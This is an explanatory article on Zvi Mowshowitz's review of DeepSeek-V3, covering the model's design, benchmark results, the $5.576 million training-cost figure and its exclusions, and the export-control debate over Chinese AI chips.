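# Zvi Mowshowitz on DeepSeek-V3's six-million-dollar training run

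## DeepSeek-V3 and what Mowshowitz wrote about it

On 31 December 2024 Zvi Mowshowitz, author of the newsletter *Don't Worry About the Vase*, published *DeekSeek v3: The Six Million Dollar Model* (the misspelling is in the original title). The post reviews DeepSeek-V3, a language model the Chinese company DeepSeek had released five days earlier with a stated training cost of $5.576 million. Mowshowitz judged V3 the best open model and the best model at its price. He considered it plausibly as capable as GPT-4o, then OpenAI's standard model, but less capable than Anthropic's counterpart, Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

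"Open" here means that DeepSeek published the model's weights, the numbers that make it up, so that anyone could download, run and alter it. The licence still prohibited some uses, including military ones and harming minors, according to deeplearning.ai's *DeepSeek Ups the Open Weights Ante*.

The post is structured like a product review. It opens with the verdict, then summarizes the design and the price. Most of it covers test scores and other people's impressions, which Mowshowitz quotes from social media with a line or two of comment. A shorter last part discusses export controls and relations with China. Mowshowitz gives the training cost only a few lines and does not forecast share prices.

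DeepSeek was about a year and a half old. Liang Wenfeng founded it in Hangzhou in July 2023 as an offshoot of High-Flyer, the algorithmic trading hedge fund he also runs. According to Kevin Xu's essay in ChinaTalk's *DeepSeek's Edge*, the fund paid for the research because venture capitalists had turned Liang down. High-Flyer had bought 10,000 of Nvidia's A100 chips for its trading before the United States restricted their sale. DeepSeek ran its own data centres, while OpenAI and Anthropic rented theirs from Microsoft and Amazon. Xu thought this gave DeepSeek's engineers an unusually close knowledge of their machines, and V3's design supports his view.

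### How V3 saves computation

A language model reads and writes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Its parameters are the numbers that training adjusts. In pre-training, the longest stage, the model repeatedly predicts the next token in a vast body of text, and the training software changes the parameters slightly to improve the predictions. An ordinary "dense" model uses every parameter to process every token, so the computation per token grows roughly in proportion to the model's size.

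V3 breaks that link with a mixture of experts, a design in which each token passes through only a few of many sub-networks. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), by DeepSeek's own staff, describes a model with 61 layers. All but the first three contain one shared expert, which handles every token, and 256 others, from which a router picks eight for each token. As a result, only 37 billion of V3's 671 billion parameters are active for any one token. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (Zhao, Deng and colleagues, 2025), a later paper from the same company, puts the training computation at about 250 billion arithmetic operations per token, compared with 2,448 billion for Llama 3.1 405B, a dense model from Meta with fewer total parameters.

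Without correction, a router tends to overuse a few experts, which become a bottleneck while the chips holding the others sit idle. The usual remedy is to add a penalty for imbalance to the training objective, but a strong penalty makes the model worse. DeepSeek instead gave each expert a small bias that affects only whether the router picks it, lowering the bias after each training step if the expert was overloaded and raising it if it was underused. Mowshowitz lists this method, "auxiliary-loss-free load balancing", without explaining it. In a trial on a model of 229 billion parameters, the change raised the score on HumanEval, a programming test, from 40.2 to 46.3, but lowered the score on MMLU, a general-knowledge test, by about a point.

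V3 also uses less memory when generating text. To write each token, a model uses two lists of numbers, the "keys" and "values", for every earlier token. It stores these lists to avoid recomputing them, so the store grows with the length of the text. V3 has 128 attention heads, the units that use these lists, and storing separate keys and values of 128 numbers per head would take about 4 megabytes per token. Multi-head latent attention instead stores one compressed list of 512 numbers that all the heads share, plus 64 that encode position. At two bytes per number across 61 layers, this takes about 70 kilobytes per token. Llama 405B, which saves space by letting groups of heads share keys and values, needs 516 kilobytes. At V3's maximum text length of 128,000 tokens, the totals are about 9 gigabytes for V3 and 66 for Llama. The saving matters mostly for the cost of running the model.

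DeepSeek also did most of the arithmetic in training with 8-bit numbers instead of 16-bit ones, which halves the memory they take and in theory doubles the speed. But 8 bits can express very few distinct values, and numbers in a group share a scale, so one unusually large number can make that scale coarse for the whole group. The engineers kept the groups small, scaling intermediate results 128 at a time, and frequently moved running totals into a more precise format. They left the most sensitive parts of the model at higher precision throughout. On two smaller models, each trained on roughly a trillion tokens, the training error stayed within 0.25% of a 16-bit run. According to Zhao and colleagues, no large open model had used 8-bit training before.

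The last piece of engineering answers a handicap in the chips. DeepSeek trained V3 on 2,048 H800s, a version of Nvidia's H100 with slower chip-to-chip links, made for sale to China under US export rules. Nvidia had cut the link speed from 900 to 400 gigabytes per second. This hurts a mixture of experts in particular, because the experts sit on different chips and every token has to travel to its eight and back. Left alone, V3's chips would have spent about as much time on communication as on computation. DeepSeek's remedies were these:

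- The router may send a token to experts on at most four servers (a server holds eight chips). One copy crosses the slow network to each server, and the faster links inside pass it on.
- On each chip, 20 of the 132 processing units do nothing but move data, running code that DeepSeek wrote for the purpose.
- A scheduling method, DualPipe, interleaves two streams of work, so that one computes while the other waits for its data.

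With all of this in place, by DeepSeek's account, nearly all the communication happened behind the computation and cost almost no extra time.

Mowshowitz admired the work but guessed that because DeepSeek had optimised so hard for one set of machines, everyone else would have to work out how to run the model on theirs. He cited a user called Nistren, who got V3 running on eight AMD chips at 17 tokens per second, which the user estimated was a tenth of the proper speed. The rate fell to 2 per second once the text passed 60,000 tokens. Part of the difficulty is that V3 uses only 37 billion parameters for each token but has to keep all 671 billion in memory. DeepSeek acknowledged that small teams would find the model hard to run, and its recommended set-up for generating text starts at 320 chips.

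His technical summary contains two small errors that don't affect his argument. He says the model was trained on 15.1 trillion tokens, but the figure in the technical report is 14.8 trillion. He also writes of 37 billion "active tokens" when he means active parameters.

### What the scores were worth

How much V3's low training cost matters depends on how good the model is. Simon Willison, a programmer and popular blogger, took its scores to mean that a "frontier-class" model now cost less than $6 million to train. Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher whom Willison quotes, was nearly as impressed, because V3 looked stronger than Llama 405B and used about an eleventh of the chip time. But Karpathy made his praise conditional on the model also passing "vibe checks", the informal trials users run to find out whether a model is as good as its scores.

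Mowshowitz's post is in large part a collection of such checks. His working rule was that benchmarks are good "negative selection": a model with poor scores is poor, but high scores do not establish that a model belongs with Claude Sonnet. V3's scores were certainly high. This is a selection from the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report*, in per cent except for Codeforces, which is a percentile among human competitors:

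| Test | Subject | V3 | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | competition mathematics | 90.2 | 74.6 | 78.3 |
| Codeforces | programming contests | 51.6 | 23.6 | 20.3 |
| MMLU-Pro | academic multiple choice | 75.9 | 72.6 | 78.0 |
| GPQA Diamond | doctoral-level science | 59.1 | 49.9 | 65.0 |
| SWE-bench Verified | repairing real software | 42.0 | 38.8 | 50.8 |
| IFEval | following explicit instructions | 86.1 | 84.3 | 86.5 |
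| SimpleQA | short factual questions | 24.9 | 38.2 | 28.4 |

Even by DeepSeek's own figures, Sonnet was ahead in science and software repair. V3's big leads are in mathematics and contest programming, for which it had special training. After pre-training, DeepSeek fine-tuned V3 partly on worked solutions from an internal version of R1, the reasoning model it would release in January 2025. When the company trained V3's predecessor on the same kind of material, the model's MATH-500 score rose from 74.6 to 83.2, which is a real gain in mathematics but little evidence of improvement in other work.

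Outside testers also ranked V3 highly. Willison noted in *deepseek-ai/DeepSeek-V3-Base* that it had entered Paul Gauthier's Aider coding leaderboard in second place with 48.4%, ahead of Sonnet. The Decoder (2025) reported that the testing firm Artificial Analysis gave V3 80 points on a composite index, in the same tier as Sonnet and Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro. Mowshowitz called V3's result in the Arena, where users vote between two models' answers, impressive "with the usual caveats".

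DeepSeek-V3's worst result in the post is 22nd place on AidanBench. McLaughlin, Uppuluri and colleagues describe the benchmark in *AidanBench* as a test of whether a model can produce novel ideas in answer to open-ended questions. In an early public version of the code, the program repeatedly gives the model a question such as "Why did Rome fall?" and forbids any answer the model has already given. The round ends when another model marks an answer as incoherent or when an answer is too similar to an earlier one. Each new answer earns 1 minus its similarity to the nearest earlier answer, and the score is the sum.

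Aidan McLaughlin attributed V3's rank to laboratories training heavily on mathematics, code and academic questions, which raises scores in those areas but not on unfamiliar tasks. Teortaxes, a pseudonymous commentator, objected that the test combines several qualities into a single score, so a repetitive model does badly however well it follows instructions. Teortaxes wanted to see the coherence and novelty scores separately, and suspected that only the novelty score would be low, but still called V3's repetitiveness a huge defect.

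Mowshowitz accepted the AidanBench result. He thought V3 was presumably much better than 22nd overall, but really was bad at what AidanBench measures. He also argued that most benchmarks reward a single right answer, so a model that always gives the safe answer may score better on them than it performs in use. If so, the same trait would have raised V3's public scores and sharply lowered its AidanBench score. This is plausible, but he offered no measurement of it, and nobody in the exchange produced the separate scores that would have helped settle the matter.

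A user named Anton reported results on 10,000 short prompts testing whether a model obeys instructions, such as avoiding certain words or ending in a given format. V3 scored 51.7%, GPT-4o 52%, Meta's Llama-3.3-70B 59% and Sonnet 64.9%. With that many prompts, chance accounts for a point or so, so V3 and GPT-4o are effectively tied and Sonnet is clearly ahead. On IFEval, a public test of much the same skill, V3 and Sonnet are less than half a point apart. Mowshowitz was warning about this sort of gap between public and private results. However, Anton's prompts came from one user's internal work, and no outsider could check them. Havard Ihle's private coding benchmark also put V3 about level with GPT-4o and below Sonnet.

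The remaining evidence is anecdotal and mixed, from people who followed no common procedure and tried whatever they happened to need. The programmer Taelin asked Sonnet and V3 for a routine to display a complicated program in readable form. Sonnet failed, and V3 succeeded on the first attempt. After more use, Taelin rated Sonnet smarter, "but not by much". Quintin Pope found V3 better than Sonnet at keeping to the established facts of a story but worse at working out what followed from them. Simo Ryu reported that V3 fell into endless repetition, which he had rarely seen since 2022, and Teortaxes confirmed that such loops were its worst failing.

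One anecdote spread more widely than the others because it seemed to bear on V3's origins. Riley Goodside asked various models which version they were, and V3 answered correctly. Lucas Beyer then asked V3 the same question eight times, and five times it identified itself as GPT-4. Some took this as evidence that DeepSeek had trained on OpenAI's outputs. Mowshowitz thought the evidence weak, because statements by an AI that it is GPT-4 are common on the internet, and he noted that Google's Gemini, asked in Chinese, sometimes gave the name of a Baidu model. He inferred only that DeepSeek had filtered its data less well than it might have. With only eight trials, the true rate at which V3 called itself GPT-4 could also be anywhere from about a quarter to nine-tenths.

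Later measurements make V3 look closer to Sonnet on average than the post suggests. The *DeepSeek-V3* page from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI models, gives V3 132 on a composite index and the October 2024 Sonnet 133. It ranks V3 fifth of the 87 models tracked when V3 was released, and 160th of 248 by December 2026. V3 leads by 65% to 57% on hard mathematics problems but trails by 19% to 41% on SimpleBench, which Epoch classes as conceptual reasoning. Epoch also has Sonnet ahead on the Aider coding test, 52% to 48%, although V3 was ahead on the leaderboard in December 2024. "Not as good as Sonnet" holds up for particular abilities, including instruction-following and conceptual reasoning, but the two models were close to tied overall.

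### The price and the 53-fold claim

DeepSeek charged $0.14 per million input tokens and $0.28 per million output tokens for V3, while Sonnet cost $3 and $15. Some people claimed at the time that V3 outperformed Sonnet at a 53rd of the price, a figure that comes from dividing Sonnet's output price by V3's.

Mowshowitz did not dispute the price, which he called the one benchmark that is impossible to fake, but he objected to the word "outperformed". He thought the evidence supported only the claim that V3 beat GPT-4o on most benchmarks at a tenth of the price, and that the television network CNBC had been "a bit hoodwinked" in its enthusiastic coverage. If V3 could not do everything people paid Sonnet for, the price ratio compared two different products.

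The ratio was also less solid than Mowshowitz allowed, because it applies only to output and uses a promotional V3 price whose end date he didn't mention. On input, the gap was about 21-fold. DeepSeek (2024) had announced on the day of release that it would keep its previous model's rates until 8 February 2025 and then charge $0.27 for input and $1.10 for output. TechNode (2025) reported the increase around that date. At the new rates, Sonnet cost about 14 times as much as V3 for output and 11 times as much for input.

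Taelin had already found a use for both models. His method was to split a codebase into small pieces, ask V3 whether each one needed changing, and send Sonnet only the pieces that did.

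## What the $5.576 million covers and what it leaves out

DeepSeek did not take the $5.576 million from its accounts. Its engineers counted the GPU-hours that training took (one GPU-hour is one graphics processor, the chip used to train AI models, running for one hour) and multiplied the total by $2, an assumed rent for an H800. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* gives this breakdown:

| Stage | GPU-hours | Cost at $2 an hour |
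|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | 2,664,000 | $5,328,000 |
| Extending the maximum text length | 119,000 | $238,000 |
| Post-training (fine-tuning and reinforcement learning) | 5,000 | $10,000 |
| Total | 2,788,000 | $5,576,000 |

The $5.576 million covers only the price of renting the chips for the training run that produced the released model. Pre-training makes up about 96% of that sum and took 1,300 hours on each of the cluster's 2,048 chips, or about 54 days.

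Mowshowitz thought in December that $2 an hour was "if anything high". Epoch AI, in a later estimate of OpenAI's spending, assumed $1.50 to $3 per H100 hour and took $2 as the general trend. At those rates, V3's final run would cost between $4.2 million and $8.4 million, so the choice of rate doesn't change the order of magnitude.

### Checking the arithmetic

Outsiders can check the reported GPU-hours against the computation the model needed. As a rule of thumb, training takes six arithmetic operations per active parameter per token, two to make the prediction and four to work out how to adjust the parameter. For V3 that is 6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion, or about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations. To finish in 2,664,000 GPU-hours, each chip had to average about 340 trillion operations a second. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) gives the H800's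 peak as 989 trillion at 16-bit precision, and the chip is faster at the 8-bit precision that V3 mostly used. The chips therefore had to run at about a third of their 16-bit peak, which is an ordinary rate.

Epoch AI's *What went into training DeepSeek R1*, from early 2025, contains the same calculation. The chips ran at about 23% of their peak 8-bit capacity. Epoch concluded that the reported hours were "if anything high" for such a model, and attributed the run's high cost to the traffic between experts. It estimated, using deliberately pessimistic assumptions, that sending every token to its experts once would have occupied the network for 11 days, and training needs several such transfers.

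Part of the public suspicion came from a comparison with Llama 3 70B, a Meta model that used about twice as much computation as V3 and scored well below it. Epoch attributed the difference to better methods, since the Llama model lacked many of V3's design features.

Zhao and colleagues later reported measuring V3 training at 272.8 billion tokens a day on 2,048 H800s. At that rate, training on 14.8 trillion tokens takes 54 days. Because DeepSeek's own staff made the measurement, it can show that the company's account is consistent but not that it is true.

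William Press, a computer scientist at the University of Texas, made a more independent check in *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025). He put V3's dimensions into general formulas for the cost of training a language model and got 2.9 × 10²⁴ operations and about 2.5 million GPU-hours, against the 2.8 million DeepSeek reported. His dollar figure was lower, $2.9 million, because he assumed a chip costs $10,000 a year, or about $1.14 an hour. Press called the agreement remarkably good and concluded that V3 still followed the usual scaling laws.

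The match is partly luck, because Press made two errors that work in opposite directions. He assumed that most of the training used texts of 32,000 tokens, but DeepSeek extended V3 to that length only after pre-training, so this inflates his count. He also counted a multiplication and an addition together as one operation, where the usual convention is two, which lowers it. With a text length of 4,096 tokens and the usual convention, his formula gives about 247 billion operations per token. This is close to the 250 billion that Zhao and colleagues give, which supports his formula despite his errors in applying it.

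Anyone can confirm the number of active parameters from the public weights, but readers have to trust DeepSeek's figure for the number of training tokens. The cost is proportional to that number. Epoch found 14.8 trillion tokens reasonable and in line with other models of V3's size.

### Research compute

Right after giving the $5.576 million total, DeepSeek's technical report states that this figure excludes "prior research and ablation experiments on architectures, algorithms, or data". (An ablation experiment trains a model without one of its ingredients to find out what that ingredient contributes.) This work has computing costs too. In December, Mowshowitz called the estimate "fair, if you exclude non-compute costs, which is standard". A reader would take this to mean that the total includes all the computing. Mowshowitz had read the report but did not mention the exclusion.

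Nathan Lambert, who works on open language models at the research institute Ai2, also warned readers against the number in his January 2025 critique, *DeepSeek V3 and the actual cost of training frontier AI models*. He later added a note, prompted by Teortaxes, that DeepSeek itself had said the figure was incomplete.

The $5.576 million leaves out research compute, the chip time spent on experiments, tests and failed runs before the final run. Laboratories usually try ideas on thousands of small models, of perhaps 1 to 7 billion parameters, and train at full size only once they expect success. Lambert's team fine-tuned about 1,000 versions of Tülu 3, an Ai2 model, to settle on a recipe, and a table like DeepSeek's would include only one of them. Lambert guessed that the pre-training experiments for V3 took two to four times the reported computation. At $2 per chip-hour, that adds $11 million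 to $22 million to the cost of the final run. That estimate does not include the cost of the internal R1 model that produced some of V3's fine-tuning data.

Lambert's range comes from general practice in the field and not from any information about DeepSeek. Figures from other companies suggest it may be low. Denain and Wu, writing for Epoch AI, compared final runs with all research and development computing at three companies:

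- At OpenAI in 2024, final runs took 9.6% of about $5 billion.
- At Z.ai, a Chinese company, they took 12.3% of $216 million.
- At MiniMax, also Chinese, they took 22.6% of $141 million.

The totals for the two Chinese companies come from their filings to list shares in Hong Kong. OpenAI's total comes from papers shown to investors in September 2024, which included projections for the last months of the year. Epoch had to estimate the final runs itself for all three companies, with wide margins of error. MiniMax's share falls to about 12% without its video models.

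If V3's final run made up a similar share, DeepSeek's computing bill for the whole project was between $25 million and $58 million. Lambert's guess implies $17 million to $28 million. The company-wide shares also cover projects unrelated to any released model, so they probably overstate the cost of one model. DeepSeek's bill may also have been lower because a company that follows others can skip experiments whose results it already knows. Denain and Wu found the evidence for this effect inconclusive, since MiniMax fits the theory but Z.ai doesn't.

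### Chips, staff and a year of operations

DeepSeek trained V3 on its own cluster, and the $5.576 million does not include the cost of buying it. Lambert put the market price of an H100 at $30,000. At that price, 2,048 chips would cost about $61 million, eleven times the cost of the final run.

The $5.576 million in rent already includes a share of the chips' $61 million purchase price, so the two should not be added together. Renting out the cluster around the clock at $2 an hour per chip would bring in about $36 million a year, enough to pay for the chips in under two years, ignoring electricity and other costs. A newcomer would need the $61 million before starting, but $5.576 million is a reasonable charge for V3's eight weeks on a cluster that was later used for other jobs.

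The $5.576 million does not include staff. Lambert counted 139 technical authors on the V3 report and thought they could easily cost more than $10 million a year. That minimum is low, at about $72,000 per author. *DeepSeek Debates* (Patel, Kourabi and colleagues, 2025) reported that DeepSeek had allegedly offered promising candidates more than $1.3 million.

Lambert's broadest estimate was that a year of operations at DeepSeek cost closer to $500 million than to $5.5 million, though he admitted knowing little about business costs in China. Most of that cost comes from a fleet of more than 10,000 chips. The estimate covers the whole company, which also developed other models and served users, so not all of it can be attributed to V3.

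Patel and colleagues at the research firm SemiAnalysis gave higher figures. On 31 January 2025, they estimated that DeepSeek had access to about 50,000 Nvidia Hopper chips, the generation that includes the H100 and the versions made for China. They put the total spent on servers at about $1.6 billion, with another $944 million to operate them, and said they were confident that hardware spending alone was well over $500 million. They called the $6 million headline figure "wrong" and compared it to quoting one item from a product's bill of materials as the price of the whole product.

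Alexandr Wang, the head of the data company Scale AI, said on CNBC that DeepSeek had 50,000 H100s. heise's *DeepSeek*, a German news report, suggested that he had confused the H100 with the whole Hopper generation. It broke the SemiAnalysis estimate down into 10,000 H100s, 10,000 H800s and 30,000 H20s, which have far less computing power, plus 10,000 older A100s. Patel and colleagues also say that DeepSeek shared the chips with High-Flyer, which used some for trading. Their estimate rests on SemiAnalysis's own model of the chip market, and they published no purchase records. Even if the estimate is exactly right, it doesn't contradict the V3 figure, because a company with 50,000 chips can train a model on 2,048 of them.

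A later report allows a rough check. Huang (2026), in *冲刺IPO的DeepSeek并不缺钱*, relays figures obtained by the technology publication The Information. DeepSeek spent about 1.2 billion yuan on AI infrastructure (rented servers, chips and other computing equipment) in 2025 and about 11 billion in the first seven months of 2026. At 7.2 yuan to the dollar, the 2025 figure is about $170 million, which is 30 times the cost of V3's final run but only a third of Lambert's $500 million. The comparison is loose, because V3 dates from 2024 and the 2025 figure leaves out salaries and the chips High-Flyer already owned. Gonzalez (2026), in *China's AI leader DeepSeek raises $15B*, reported in October that analysts expected DeepSeek to list its shares soon. Its prospectus could disclose research spending, as those of MiniMax and Z.ai did.

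### What R1 added

By late January 2025 many people were quoting the V3 figure as the cost of R1, which DeepSeek had built on V3 and released on 20 January. DeepSeek had published no cost for R1. Patel and colleagues thought it withheld the cost deliberately, because the true amount of computation would have revealed that it had more chips than it wanted to admit. Epoch AI used the published method to estimate the cost at about $1 million, multiplying the number of training steps by the number and length of the answers generated at each step. Epoch took two of the inputs from DeepSeek's earlier work, and thought its estimate was as likely to be too high as too low.

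That estimate was too high. In a revised version of its paper *DeepSeek-R1*, published in *Nature* in September 2025, DeepSeek reported that training took 147,000 GPU-hours on 512 H800s, or $294,000 at the same $2 per GPU-hour. Of those hours, 101,000 went to R1-Zero, an experimental forerunner trained by reinforcement learning alone, 41,000 to R1 itself, and 5,000 to producing fine-tuning data.

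DeepSeek put the cost of R1's final run at about $0.29 million. The run used only about 5% as many GPU-hours as V3's, which weakens the theory that DeepSeek kept quiet to hide its chips. Like the V3 figure, this one comes from the company and is narrow. It leaves out the much larger cost of V3, as The Decoder pointed out, and the preparatory experiments DeepSeek ran on A100s with a 30-billion-parameter model. Together, the final runs of V3 and R1 cost $5.87 million.

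### The January corrections and the charge of lying

Mowshowitz returned to the number on 27 January 2025, when it was all over the news. He still believed that DeepSeek had done the run on H800s for about $5.5 million, but he now added that the full cost was "orders of magnitude more". Two days later, in *DeepSeek: Lemon, It's Wednesday*, he explained that the figure was the cloud-market price of the computation that went directly into V3. DeepSeek had used its own cluster, which cost far more to assemble. The figure also excluded the cost of turning V3 into R1, hiring engineers, working out the methods, and collecting the data.

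This is much better than the single sentence in the December post, although it still doesn't list research compute separately. Mowshowitz was right that R1 cost more than V3 alone, but the extra training turned out to be one of the smallest costs left out.

Whether the total development cost is "orders of magnitude" above the published figure depends on what one counts. The final run, Lambert's range for research compute and a year of staff at his minimum come to between $27 million and $38 million, or five to seven times the published figure. Epoch's least favourable ratio would raise that to about twelve times. The total reaches a hundred times only if one counts the company's whole fleet of chips and a full year of its operations. Total development cost includes the final run, research compute, staff, data and the cost of owning and running the chips. It has no single value for V3 because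 most of the larger items also served other projects.

Other critics went further and accused DeepSeek of lying. Palmer Luckey, a defence-technology entrepreneur, called the $5 million figure bogus and a Chinese "psyop" (psychological operation). Mowshowitz rejected both descriptions. He thought people often used the number "in a highly bogus way" by equating V3's direct computing cost with the whole cost of creating R1, and that Americans had mostly misled themselves.

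Mowshowitz agreed that DeepSeek had a strong motive to understate its costs, and when Teortaxes declared that the company would never lie, he called this naive. He would still believe the $5.576 million figure until he saw convincing evidence against it, and he thought the work would be impressive even if DeepSeek had understated the cost somewhat.

The evidence favours him. The reported GPU hours fit the model's size and the chips' speed, and Epoch found no sign of underreporting. DeepSeek also stated the main exclusion beside the total, which would be odd if it meant to deceive. If the company had secretly trained V3 on H100s, as rumoured, that would matter for export controls but would hardly change the cost, since an H100 computes at the same speed as an H800 and rents for about $2 an hour. Nobody outside the company can check the number of tokens or the claim that the run needed no restart,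 so the cost could be moderately understated. But an understatement of ten or a hundred times would require an implausible amount of hidden training.

The more damaging error was comparing the number with OpenAI's entire budget. OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research computing in 2024, some 900 times the cost of V3's final run, but that money paid for a year of experiments and many models. Patel and colleagues put the training of Claude 3.5 Sonnet in the tens of millions of dollars, which makes V3 several times cheaper on a like-for-like basis. In his December 2025 review, *DeepSeek v3.2 Is Okay And Cheap But Slow*, Mowshowitz blamed part of the panic on the comparison with OpenAI's budget. He wrote that V3 had been "misleadingly known as the 'six million dollar model'", a label he had used in his own title a year earlier.

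## Export controls, the US–China race and the call for talks

Since October 2022 the United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China. In a few sentences of his December post, Mowshowitz took V3 as a reason for strong export controls. He reasoned that DeepSeek lacked computing power, and that making do with a limited supply of H800s had made its engineers better at saving computation than they would otherwise have been. Many people drew the opposite conclusion when V3 came out. They thought the restrictions had failed, because a Chinese company had built a strong model anyway.

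The conclusion doesn't follow from those two claims alone, since a company that has learned to manage with few chips may not need many more. Mowshowitz supplied the missing step on 29 January 2025, and with it the argument runs as follows:

- DeepSeek was short of chips.
- The shortage pushed it to become efficient.
- Efficiency raises what each chip yields but does not replace chips.
- The United States therefore has more reason to keep strong controls.

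### The chip shortage

The best evidence of a shortage comes from DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, who told an interviewer in July 2024 that money had never been the company's problem, but bans on advanced chips were a problem. Gregory Allen quotes him in *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race*, an early 2025 assessment from CSIS, a research institute in Washington. Allen adds that DeepSeek stopped accepting new users when its app became popular. The company blamed cyberattacks, but Allen thought it had probably run out of computing capacity.

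Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, supports the controls but denied that DeepSeek was much shorter of chips than Anthropic and its other American rivals. In his January 2025 essay *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, he started from the SemiAnalysis estimate that DeepSeek had 50,000 Hopper chips and guessed that the major US companies had no more than two or three times as many. More than half of DeepSeek's Hopper chips were the much weaker H20s, though, so the real gap was wider.

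The H800s are a bigger difficulty for Mowshowitz, because Nvidia sold them legally. The rules of October 2022 blocked a chip only if it exceeded limits on both processing power and link speed. According to CSIS, US officials assumed that Nvidia would need years to design a chip that stayed under one of the limits. But Nvidia builds fuses into its chips to switch off defective parts, and it used them to slow the links on finished A100s. The H800 needed only minor redesign. Officials understood the mistake by December 2022 but did not correct it until October 2023. In the twelve months between the original rules and the correction, Nvidia's sales to China exceeded $9 billion, though not all of that was for AI chips.

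DeepSeek therefore trained V3 on a chip that the US government had meant to keep out of China. This means V3 can't show whether a working ban would succeed, a problem the December post does not mention. In RAND's *DeepSeek's Lesson* (2025), Ashley Lin and Lennart Heim considered what a working ban would have done. DeepSeek would have had to use H20s, which have 6.7 times less computing power than H100s. With the same number of chips, V3's 54 days of pre-training would have taken about a year if computing speed were the only limit.

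### Scarcity and efficiency

Opponents of the controls agree with Mowshowitz that scarcity made DeepSeek efficient. The Brookings commentary *DeepSeek shows the limits of US export controls on AI chips* (2025) gives this as the main reason to think that the controls speed up Chinese progress. It argues that American engineers with plenty of chips feel less pressure to use them well, while Chinese engineers have to find better methods, and that China will have both the methods and the chips once it can make leading chips of its own. A reader made a similar point under the December post, writing that a glut of computing power breeds dinosaurs and elephants, while scarcity, above some minimum, breeds humans. Fortune (2026) was still reporting this view sixteen months later, and added that US pressure had also hastened China's plans to make its own chips.

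Several defenders of the controls reject the claim that a shortage of chips made DeepSeek more innovative. Amodei denied that the controls were the main cause of DeepSeek's innovations and credited talented engineers. He estimated that the cost of reaching a given level of ability was falling about fourfold a year, so V3 was at best in line with the trend. Allen pointed out that every leading laboratory was already working on efficiency, and that DeepSeek's parent company had been obsessed with it before the controls existed. RAND's Lin and Heim added that if scarcity produced better research, start-ups with few chips would lead the field. Scarcity also limits the number of experiments a company can run.

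V3's design offers some support to each side. Compressing the stored keys and values saves money for any laboratory, whatever chips it uses. But DeepSeek also limited each token to four servers and reserved some processing units for moving data to make up for the H800's slow links, so some of its ingenuity went into recovering speed that the export rules had taken away. Mowshowitz's claim holds for that part of the work, but that kind of innovation doesn't put China ahead.

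### Why more chips still help

In the 29 January post, Mowshowitz argued that DeepSeek would have got better results from the same methods with more computing power, and that richer laboratories could now adopt those methods. He quoted Noam Brown, a researcher at OpenAI, who called algorithmic breakthroughs and scaling complementary. Better algorithms improve the performance a laboratory gets from a given amount of computation, and scaling increases that amount.

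In a hypothetical example from Amodei's essay, a model that costs $1 million to train solves 20% of a set of coding tasks, a $10 million model solves 40%, and a $100 million model solves 60%, so each tenfold increase in spending adds 20 percentage points. A method that halves the computation needed for a given result would then add about 6 points at every budget. If all laboratories adopt it, one with ten times as many chips as another stays 20 points ahead. DeepSeek published its methods, so American companies could apply them to far larger clusters. The largest at the time, xAI's Colossus, had 200,000 H100s, about a hundred times as many chips as DeepSeek used for V3.

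The example supports keeping the controls, but it doesn't show that V3 strengthened the case for them. The 20-point lead is the same before and after the new method, and the number of chips needed for any fixed ability falls. Lin and Heim estimate that this number has historically halved every eight months, so a country with a tenth of the chips could reach a given level about 27 months after its rival. On these assumptions, export controls delay an ability without preventing it, and their value depends on what the leading country does with the time.

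Amodei and Mowshowitz both defended export controls but disagreed about the race with China. Amodei expected AI "smarter than almost all humans at almost all things" in 2026 or 2027, and thought building it would take millions of chips. He wanted the United States and its allies to turn a temporary lead into a lasting one, which he thought they might do if China could not get those chips. Mowshowitz also wanted to keep the American advantage in chips, but he feared a race to superintelligence in which neither country had a plan for staying in control of the result.

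Lin and Heim were more concerned with administration. They wanted the government to ban the H20, give the Bureau of Industry and Security (the part of the Commerce Department that runs the controls) more staff and money, and act faster. Reports of a planned ban on high-bandwidth memory, a component of AI chips, appeared in July 2024, but the ban did not come until December, which gave China months to stockpile.

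Allen expected the least from export controls. He thought they could at best slow China, and only if the United States stopped large-scale smuggling and kept Huawei and the chipmaker SMIC from producing a good substitute for Nvidia's chips. He also argued, as the December post did not, that Nvidia could not make enough chips to meet demand, so each one it didn't sell to China went to another customer, usually an American one.

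### Two years of evidence

The first test of Mowshowitz's view that good engineers can't simply make up for bad chips came when DeepSeek tried to use Chinese ones. In August 2025 his post *DeepSeek v3.1 Is Not Having a Moment* quoted a Financial Times report that the authorities had encouraged DeepSeek to train its next model on Huawei's Ascend processors. Persistent technical problems forced the company back to Nvidia for training, and it missed a planned May release. This supports Mowshowitz's view, but as he noted, Beijing caused part of the delay by advising a company short of computing power not to use the chips it had. ChinaTalk later reported other causes, including internal disagreements over training and the loss of important staff.

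DeepSeek released V4 in April 2026. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) estimated that the model trailed the best American ones by three to six months. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government testing body that had fixed its list of tests in advance, estimated eight months. The choice of tests explains much of the difference. On one mathematics competition, V4 scored 97% and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 100%. The gap was wider on two tests whose questions are not public. V4 scored 44% on translating software between programming languages, compared with 78% for GPT-5.5, and 46% on abstract puzzles, compared with 79%.

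Chris McGuire, one of three fellows who assessed V4 in CFR's *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry*, cited a lead of about seven months (CFR is the Council on Foreign Relations). Mowshowitz had written in December 2025 that DeepSeek had always been many months behind, "likely about eight". The estimates are close together, apart from DeepSeek's own:

| Date | Source | Subject | Months behind |
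|---|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | Amodei | V3 | 7–10 |
| December 2025 | Mowshowitz | DeepSeek's models in general | about 8 |
| April 2026 | DeepSeek | V4 | 3–6 |
| April 2026 | McGuire | Chinese models in general | about 7 |
| May 2026 | CAISI | V4 | about 8 |

Seven or eight months is a larger gap than it may seem. Allen cites Epoch AI estimates that better algorithms and growing computing resources together multiplied AI's effective computing power by 13.8 a year. At that rate, a laboratory eight months behind has about a sixth of the leader's effective computing power.

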